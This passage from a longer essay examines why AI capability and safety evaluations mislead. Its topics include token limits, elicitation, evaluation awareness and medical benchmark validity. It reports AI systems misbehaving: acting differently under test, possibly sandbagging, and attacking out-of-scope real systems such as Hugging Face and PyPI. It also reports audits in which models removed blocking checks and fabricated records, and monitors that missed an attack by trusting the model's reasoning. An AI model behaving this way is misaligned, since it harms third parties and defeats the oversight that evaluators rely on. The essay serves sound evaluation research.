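Repeating the test may add little evidence. Failing a second test with a detection rate of 60 percent would lower the 15 percent to 7 percent if the two tests missed capable models independently. If both miss them because of the same token limit, the second failure adds almost no evidence, and neither would fifty more.

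Evaluators rarely know the detection rate. To measure it, they would need several models known to have the capability, and there may be none for a new dangerous capability. They can, however, repeat a test with better elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out a model's best performance. If the model then passes, the earlier test missed the capability, but if it fails again, both tests may have missed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, says that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

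### Too few tokens and too few tries

The best measurements of how much capability tests miss come from varying the computing budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The larger budget was affordable, at about $10 a run on average and less than $60 at most.

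A fixed token limit distorts test results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model finished AISI's 32-step network attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, the test would have had no chance of detecting that a model could complete the attack, and even Claude Mythos Preview would have seemed unable to do it. A developer who had initially put the chance that a model could complete the attack at 30 percent should not have changed that estimate after such a failure.

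The limit also changes how capable the strongest models look overall. AISI estimates their time horizon, the length of cyber task they complete 80 percent of the time, at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI still uses the lower limit in some of its work, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The lower limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but failing a task at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence that a model can't do it.

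An attacker needs no special skill to give a model more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau.

Outside computer security the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual limits on five other benchmarks and averaged the gains over six models:

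| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line computer work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

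The two large gains varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. In computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly found that larger budgets raised scores on a set of hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve them on a benchmark for defenders. So we can't assume that a model that failed would have succeeded with more tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. It may help less with laboratory advice, where the user learns only days later whether the cells survived.

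A test result also depends on how many tries the model gets. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone breaking into a computer usually gets this feedback, because a password either works or doesn't. A test that accepts one answer and gives no feedback can therefore be harder, in this respect, than the real task.

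### Tools, refusals and scoring

A test can miss nearly all of a model's capability if the model lacks the right tools. CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, included exercises on buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of them. Barnett and Thiergart report that Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. The 5 percent was therefore not the limit of the model's ability on these exercises, though the later result doesn't show that it could attack real companies.

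Refusals can look like inability, as OpenAI's two biology models with the same weights showed. Developers usually address this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this for several tests in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which are the same model with and without certain safeguards. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were more severe than the finished model's. Testing a helpful-only version may therefore also understate what the finished model can do.

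A test's format or scoring can also hide a capability. In one test in that system card, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while getting past the screening that gene synthesis companies use. To reach Anthropic's lower level of concern, a model must meet all five scoring criteria for all ten target pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one pathogen. Anthropic puts little weight on this result because the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would never produce a working virus. The company plans to drop the test.

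### Improvements after release

Even a test that brings out everything a model can do today may not cover what people get from it next year. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. To compare them, they asked how much more training computing a model without the technique would need to do equally well:

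compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing used to train the improved model, and C′ is the computing an unimproved model would need to match it. Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small language model that its makers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took more than 20 times as much computing to train. Toolformer's extra training used about 0.1 percent as much computing as its original training.

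Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a gain above 5, and any extra training needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures are rough because they come from other people's papers rather than new experiments, and papers about new techniques tend to report the ones that worked. Developers have also since built many of these techniques into their models, so the remaining gains could be smaller. Still, the AISI results show that outside choices about budget make a large difference to models from 2025 and 2026. A developer who tests a model once, before release, has no evidence about techniques that people invent afterwards.

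### The negative finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 shows how hard these problems are to avoid in practice. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross a particular capability threshold, meaning a level of capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. A model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team develop a novel chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the work would normally require.

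An outside review of the public evidence, published in September 2026, agreed with this conclusion but criticized how Anthropic reached it. One complaint was about the limit of one million tokens Anthropic set on a test in which the model had to predict how RNA sequences would perform in an unnamed measurement and then design better ones. The reviewers estimated that the people who took the same test had two to ten times the resources, and they asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with it.

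The complaint is fair, but the conclusion depends little on this test because Mythos 5.1 did well. Its average beat three-quarters of the 57 human participants, who were among the best in the field, and one of its eight attempts beat all of them at prediction. More tokens might have raised its average above the best human score, which is the higher of Anthropic's two marks. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a version with two million tokens, more time and reports on eight earlier attempts by another model, though the reports may explain some of the gain. Anthropic regards success on the test as necessary for designing new sequences but insufficient to show that a model can do it. A higher score would therefore have removed a possible source of reassurance without showing that the model had crossed the threshold.

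The negative finding rests mainly on the judgment of experts who worked with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

The outside reviewers also complained that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemical weapons. This seems the more serious problem. Suppose the model offers a world-class insight in one session out of five. If each expert has one session, the chance that all of them miss it is about 50 percent with three experts and 11 percent with ten. The result also depends on the questions the experts ask. Anthropic's own scientists, who also took part, had to use their expertise to ask questions that drew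 useful answers.

Anthropic had better evidence than a low rating, because the experts identified particular mistakes. The model made scaling errors by factors of ten and gave doses that turned out to be guesses. It also kept proposing the same design however people prompted it. Better prompting and tools reduced some of the weaknesses, but persistent effort did not fix the gaps in its ideas and knowledge. A failure is more convincing when its cause is visible, because testers can try to fix the cause and see whether the model then succeeds.

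*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, accepts the finding too, but says that evaluations for this threshold have turned from formal tests into "largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the tests. The commentary considers this acceptable as long as the developer is acting responsibly, but warns against building regulation on it. The outside reviewers wanted independent assessors to check Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological risks, as outsiders had done for some other risks. Despite the negative finding, Anthropic restricted access to the model's more dangerous biology capabilities.

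### Two premises behind safety claims

Barnett and Thiergart argue that safety cases often rest on two premises. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in evaluations probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones appear.

For misuse by people, the premise about undemonstrated capabilities only requires evaluators to find whatever an attacker could find, which means being better at elicitation than the attacker. Evaluators have some advantages, such as a version of the model without refusals and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a government. They add that a government might have little reason to work hard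 at elicitation if its own experts can already do what the model does.

The premise is less reliable for a system that acts on its own. Such a system might use abilities that no evaluator brought out, underperform in tests on purpose, or learn a missing skill from material it encounters during a task.

The premise about precursors can fail even if the precursor comes first. Suppose a developer tests its newest model every six months. If the precursor appears one month after a test and the dangerous capability appears three months later, the next test will find both. A better scaffold could also bring out both at once.

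Even when there is a warning, as there was before a model finished the 32-step attack, estimates of how much time it gives developers depend on elicitation. For models from the past year, AISI found that time horizons on cyber tasks rose about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who predicted eight months of warning from the slower trend would have only five if the faster trend held.

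Missing a precursor is less harmful if the main worry is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. If the worry is that the system might escape control during training or internal use, a test of the finished model may come too late.

If a test would usually detect a capability, a model's failure on it can greatly lower the probability that the model has that capability. Barnett and Thiergart go too far as a general rule when they conclude that failures don't provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. They are right that no test can prove a model will never do something, but a developer deciding on a release needs a probability. Their objection is strongest when nobody has a good reason to think the test would detect the capability.

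### Making a negative harder to explain away

Developers can put as much effort into elicitation as an attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the performance a motivated bad actor could get from a model by improving it after training. The paper states that elicitation can always be improved and that there is "no clear boundary" on how much effort is enough. The standard is still useful because it replaces an endless search for the model's best performance with a question about particular attackers and their resources.

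Testers can go beyond prompting by fine-tuning a model, which means training the finished model further on a narrow set of tasks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on hacking exercises and, with web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The resulting versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

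A model's failure after being trained to succeed is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than failure on an ordinary test. But the comparison with o3 is only as reassuring as the earlier judgment that o3 was below the threshold, and that judgment was also partly a negative finding. Fine-tuning also requires examples of success, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has yet thought of.

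Safety margins can allow for capabilities that testers failed to elicit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by proposing that decision-makers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest applying protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. Choosing the size of the margin is difficult, but measuring how scores change with the computing budget can help. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If every doubling of the budget raises the success rate by the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose 30 percent is the dangerous level and attackers might spend ten times as many tokens as the testers. The developer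 would then need a margin of about 18 points, so it should act once the model scores about 12 percent in testing.

That margin covers only tokens. The jump from 5 to 71 percent in the Naptime case came from better software. Few developers would accept a margin large enough to cover that jump, because they would have to restrict many harmless models. It would be better to fix the poor test set-up first and use the margin for what remains.

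Developers can also use tests that are easier than the real task. A model that has enough tokens and good tools but can't complete an attack on one of AISI's undefended networks would probably do no better against a similar network with defenders. This approach works when the testers remove obstacles and leave everything else unchanged. But easy tests stop being useful as models improve. A poor result on the RNA test would have been a good reason to doubt Mythos 5.1's ability to design new sequences, but the model succeeded, so Anthropic needs other evidence for reassurance.

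### When a negative is strong evidence

A useful sign is that a model's score stays low and stops rising as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the expected gain in points from a tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from y(B), the score at the token limit B, and y(B/2), the score at half that limit. A slope below 1 counts as a plateau. If the score rises from 20 to 20.2 percent over the last doubling, the slope is 0.7, which is below that threshold. If it rises from 20 to 22 percent, the slope is 6.6, and the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

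Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 finished the 32-step attack. Sonnet 4.5 leveled off early in the attack, but Opus 4.6 was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5's failure is better evidence of inability than Opus 4.6's, because more tokens alone would probably not have helped Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview finished under the same conditions, which shows that the test can detect this capability in a model that has it. Before any model had finished, a fault in the simulated network could have explained every failure.

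A plateau applies to only one set-up, and the score might rise again with a different scaffold. So testers should also read the records of failed runs, fix any trivial problems, and let people with different skills try to improve the result. If a fine-tuned model with good tools still fails an easier version of the task by a wide margin, and a larger budget no longer raises its score, few explanations remain other than inability. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing doesn't enable a model to solve harder tasks.

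Even a strong negative result becomes weaker evidence as people find better techniques. A company that runs a model on its own computers can then repeat the test, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result changes. A company that publishes the weights can also repeat the test, but it can't take back the copies, so it needs stronger evidence, or a wider margin, before it relies on a negative result to justify publishing.

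## From behavior under test to behavior in use

More tokens and better tools help testers find out what a model can do. A developer also needs to know its propensities, or what it tends to do. Suppose the laboratory model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus but declines to in 98 percent of test conversations. That refusal rate is reassuring only if the model will behave in use as it did under test.

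A success on a capability test depends less on this assumption, because the model has shown the skill whether or not it recognized the test. But a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse or better elsewhere.

### Why more test items do not help

Suppose testing and use differ in only one way, which is that the model sometimes takes a conversation for a test and then behaves differently. Let a be the share of test conversations it takes for tests, and b the share of real ones. Let r be its rate of misbehavior when it takes a conversation for a test, and u its rate otherwise. Then:

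rate under test = a·r + (1 − a)·u

rate in use = b·r + (1 − b)·u

rate in use − rate under test = (a − b)(u − r)

Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it believes it is being tested and 6 percent of the time when it believes the conversation is real, it will misbehave in 2 percent of test conversations and 5.5 percent of real ones.

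Adding test conversations makes this problem worse. With 2 bad responses in 100 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 7 percent, which includes the true rate in use. With 200 in 10,000, it runs from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, which excludes the true rate, so the developer would be confident in a wrong estimate.

The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (a = b) or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior (u = r). Evaluators need separate evidence that at least one of these conditions holds.

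### Detecting evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". One way to detect it is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tried this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models used clues such as formatting and artificial web pages, and sometimes named the benchmark. They also guessed "test" too often, and asking the question may make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't.

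Another way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

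These counts are more useful with a baseline from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares how often Reflection's model mentioned tests in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic, which roughly compares a and b. The rates were similar, except on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. Reflection cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

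Researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so by using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. But a probe may detect a difference that doesn't affect the model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

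Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its current measures of awareness imperfect. The company also says that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make a poor result misleading.

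### What models do when they suspect a test

Researchers can estimate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by editing its reasoning. The Decoder describes an experiment in which covert actions became more common when mentions of a test were removed and rarer when such mentions were added. Some of the improvement seen after safety training might therefore occur only in tests. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which similar edits had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model behave more safely even if its reasoning never mentions a test.

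*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real situations, and found that they behaved worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

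The difference seems to depend on what a model infers the test is about. The success rate was 61.3 percent when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In the second case, the model may have ignored real warnings because it treated them as an attacker's instructions.

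Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming the incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A single figure for awareness is too crude, because r depends on which test the model infers it is taking.

The comparison covers only six models, and the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in use. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the scores were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often each one would fail.

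Newer models may react even to a brief hint that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but reduced it only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

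Training can also produce misconduct that appears mainly in tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks rewarding cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. An evaluator who saw only the graded tasks would overestimate how badly this model behaves with ordinary users.

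### Safe choices and failures to act

A test can also mislead when awareness plays no part, since a model may avoid harm only because it fails to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* collects 700 risky moments from phone use across more than 130 apps. In one, a user asks the agent to download a song, and the screen demands payment for a subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and tapping the subscription button is unsafe. The agent might also do something irrelevant, such as leaving the page, which does no harm but isn't evidence of good judgment.

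| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM would look slightly safer than Gemini on a test that counted only unsafe actions, but in most cases it did nothing useful. When it did act, a third of its actions were unsafe, so a later version that always acted and chose no more safely would act unsafely in a third of cases. Removing the agents' screenshots also made them look safer. On a subset of cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3 to 77.0 percent.

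The rankings also reflect the weak correlation between success on ordinary tasks and safe choices. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third of the eight agents on ordinary tasks but first on the share of its relevant actions that were safe. It ranked third on safe actions as a share of all risky moments. That measure better describes how well an agent handles risky moments today. The share of relevant actions is better evidence of its judgment, although each agent acted in a different set of cases.

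The study also shows how much test instructions can matter. Claude's rate of doing nothing useful rose from 38.0 to 51.5 percent after the researchers let agents go ahead without asking when the user's request gave enough permission. The researchers scored single proposed actions in a Chinese Android environment, so the results don't show how the agents would behave over a long task on a customer's phone.

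### One prompt and a whole conversation

According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a paper published on November 13, 2026, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first, then provide the information after several follow-up questions. In the paper's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to exploit vulnerable people.

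Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate. If each response had an independent 2 percent chance of being inappropriate, about a third of conversations with 20 responses would fail. A persistent user may also make later responses riskier than the first, so developers can't reliably calculate how often conversations will fail from tests of single prompts.

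High refusal rates can also be misleading. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well, but someone in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

These changes are sensible, but a model might recognize a simulated user as artificial. Automated judges can also score the conversations incorrectly. Anthropic notes that a judge may rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if the response also contains harmful information.

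### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Kumari notes that OpenAI describes the models as highly focused on solving the evaluation, but does not explicitly conclude that they recognized it as a test.

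The break-in shows that agents pursuing a test result can attack real systems without anyone asking them to, but it doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use, where users seldom ask for hacking and most tasks have no scorer to investigate.

Anthropic's incidents provide better evidence about transfer because the company examined the transcripts and reran parts of them. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it later found a fourth. All four occurred in hacking exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

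Anthropic initially said the models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it revised that account. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

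Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it could see. Stronger signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system.

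This makes it harder to interpret counts of how often models say they are being tested. When a model writes "this is a test" in its reasoning, the statement may be a rationalization for continuing rather than the reason for its behavior. The counts could therefore overstate how often models recognize tests in some cases, though they miss recognition that models don't voice in others.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the target as a real company in its reasoning but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it. A test of whether a model can tell simulation from reality would have missed this problem, because it came from Opus 4.7's assumption about permission.

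Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, versus roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to real systems.

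The incidents don't provide a rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but most of those runs probably never gave a model the same opportunity. Such incidents can also happen without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

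AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assigned scope in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the pre-release model tended to exceed its instructions under those conditions, and did so more often than the older model.

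The 29.2 percent figure does not predict the rate for the released product, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and most users ask for other kinds of work. The rate against real targets could be lower if Astra treated the test network as a simulation. It could also be similar, since clearer signs that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions.

### Realistic scenarios and tests built from real use

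More realistic tests should make it harder for a model to tell testing from use. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, as Kumari describes. But OpenAI warns that stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. A scenario that seems realistic to current models may therefore look artificial to later ones.

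Developers can also test a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. They measured how often the responses showed several kinds of misbehavior and compared these rates with those in real traffic after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

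Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while a test made of prompts that had previously caused trouble was right in 7. Evaluation awareness was also about as common as in real traffic, so a was close to b.

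But for GPT-5.4, the method didn't do better overall than assuming that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as before. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which is when a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, while changes in what people asked mattered less.

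The method covers ordinary requests better than rare ones. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic at about 0.003 percent of responses. Misbehavior just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. Their main experiments also left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

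Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also supply their tools' responses. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate those responses, and mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. OpenAI says outside evaluators generally can't get access to private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that public chat collections gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

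### Monitoring and auditing

Before releasing a model more widely, developers can monitor how it behaves when their own staff use it. This gives direct evidence of its behavior in real work, but OpenAI warns that its researchers' work may not resemble what customers do. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss them. Safeguards that block an action also prevent developers from learning what the model would have done next.

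Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. But new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitoring isn't independent evidence if it relies on the same statements that misled people about the test.

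Developers can turn failures found through monitoring into new tests. After pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built evaluations from the failures it had observed. It reports that better performance on these evaluations led to safer behavior in production. This is useful evidence that test results can carry over to actual use, although it comes from the developer and concerns failures the company already knew about.

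OpenAI looks for other failures by giving AI agents a large computing budget to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. In these audits, models used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Anthropic says how much such a finding reveals about deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

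An audit that finds nothing, like a capability test that a model fails, is reassuring only if it would probably have found a serious problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that neither current capability evaluations nor auditing games, in which testers look for a flaw that someone has deliberately given a model, provide strong evidence that an audit would find such a problem. One reason to take this argument seriously is that Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack.

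## From examination scores to use in medicine and other high-stakes work

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities reassures a safety team, but a hospital that wants to buy an AI medical assistant looks for a high score. The serious mistake for the hospital would therefore be to overestimate the model.

Testing a model for medical use calls for different conditions than testing it for dangerous capabilities. Generous token limits and repeated tries suit the latter, and they would show a hospital how the model does at its best. But patients will get its first answer, perhaps based on notes that a tired clinician typed in a hurry, and a medical tool has to succeed nearly every time.

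### Licensing questions and real patient records

Many claims about medical AI rest on MedQA, a benchmark built from questions for the US medical licensing examination. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, point out that examiners refined this exam over decades by observing people. It checks that future doctors have the basic knowledge they need before they practice. There is no strong reason to assume it can check this for a language model.

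They tested this with records from a large academic medical center. The correct answer to each question they used was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten physicians' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the plan for a real patient, and they checked whether models reached the right decision there too. Besides accuracy on both sets, they calculated:

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching question)

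If MedQA predicted performance on real cases perfectly, α would be close to 1. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

GPT-4 was right on 29 percent of the real cases that matched questions it had answered correctly. Its other figures imply a rate of about 26 percent on cases that matched questions it had missed, so a correct answer to the question hardly raised the chance of a correct answer on the case. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives 56 and 39 percent. That is a real difference, but even 56 percent is far from what a hospital would want. Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two sets of scores as modest, but the correlation across the seven models is close to zero (about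 −0.06). Seven is a small number of models for estimating a correlation.

GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its 28 percent reflects missing answers as well as wrong ones. Two cases that share a diagnosis may also differ greatly in difficulty. These models are several generations old, so the figures don't show how well a current one would perform. The method is still useful because any hospital with electronic records could repeat it on a new model.

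Alaa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. MedQA offers a list of answers, and the models did worse as the list got longer. Its patient descriptions contain only what is needed to answer the question, while real notes mention many more medical concepts, a lot of them irrelevant. The benchmark also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds differences between benchmarks and real care that matter especially for triage, the decision about who needs care most urgently. In a benchmark, an expert has already assembled the history, and actors who play patients disclose everything. A real patient may leave out something important, so the tool has to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. Benchmarks usually count all errors equally, but sending home someone with a dangerous condition is much worse than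 ordering an unnecessary test.

### A tool that scores 95 percent

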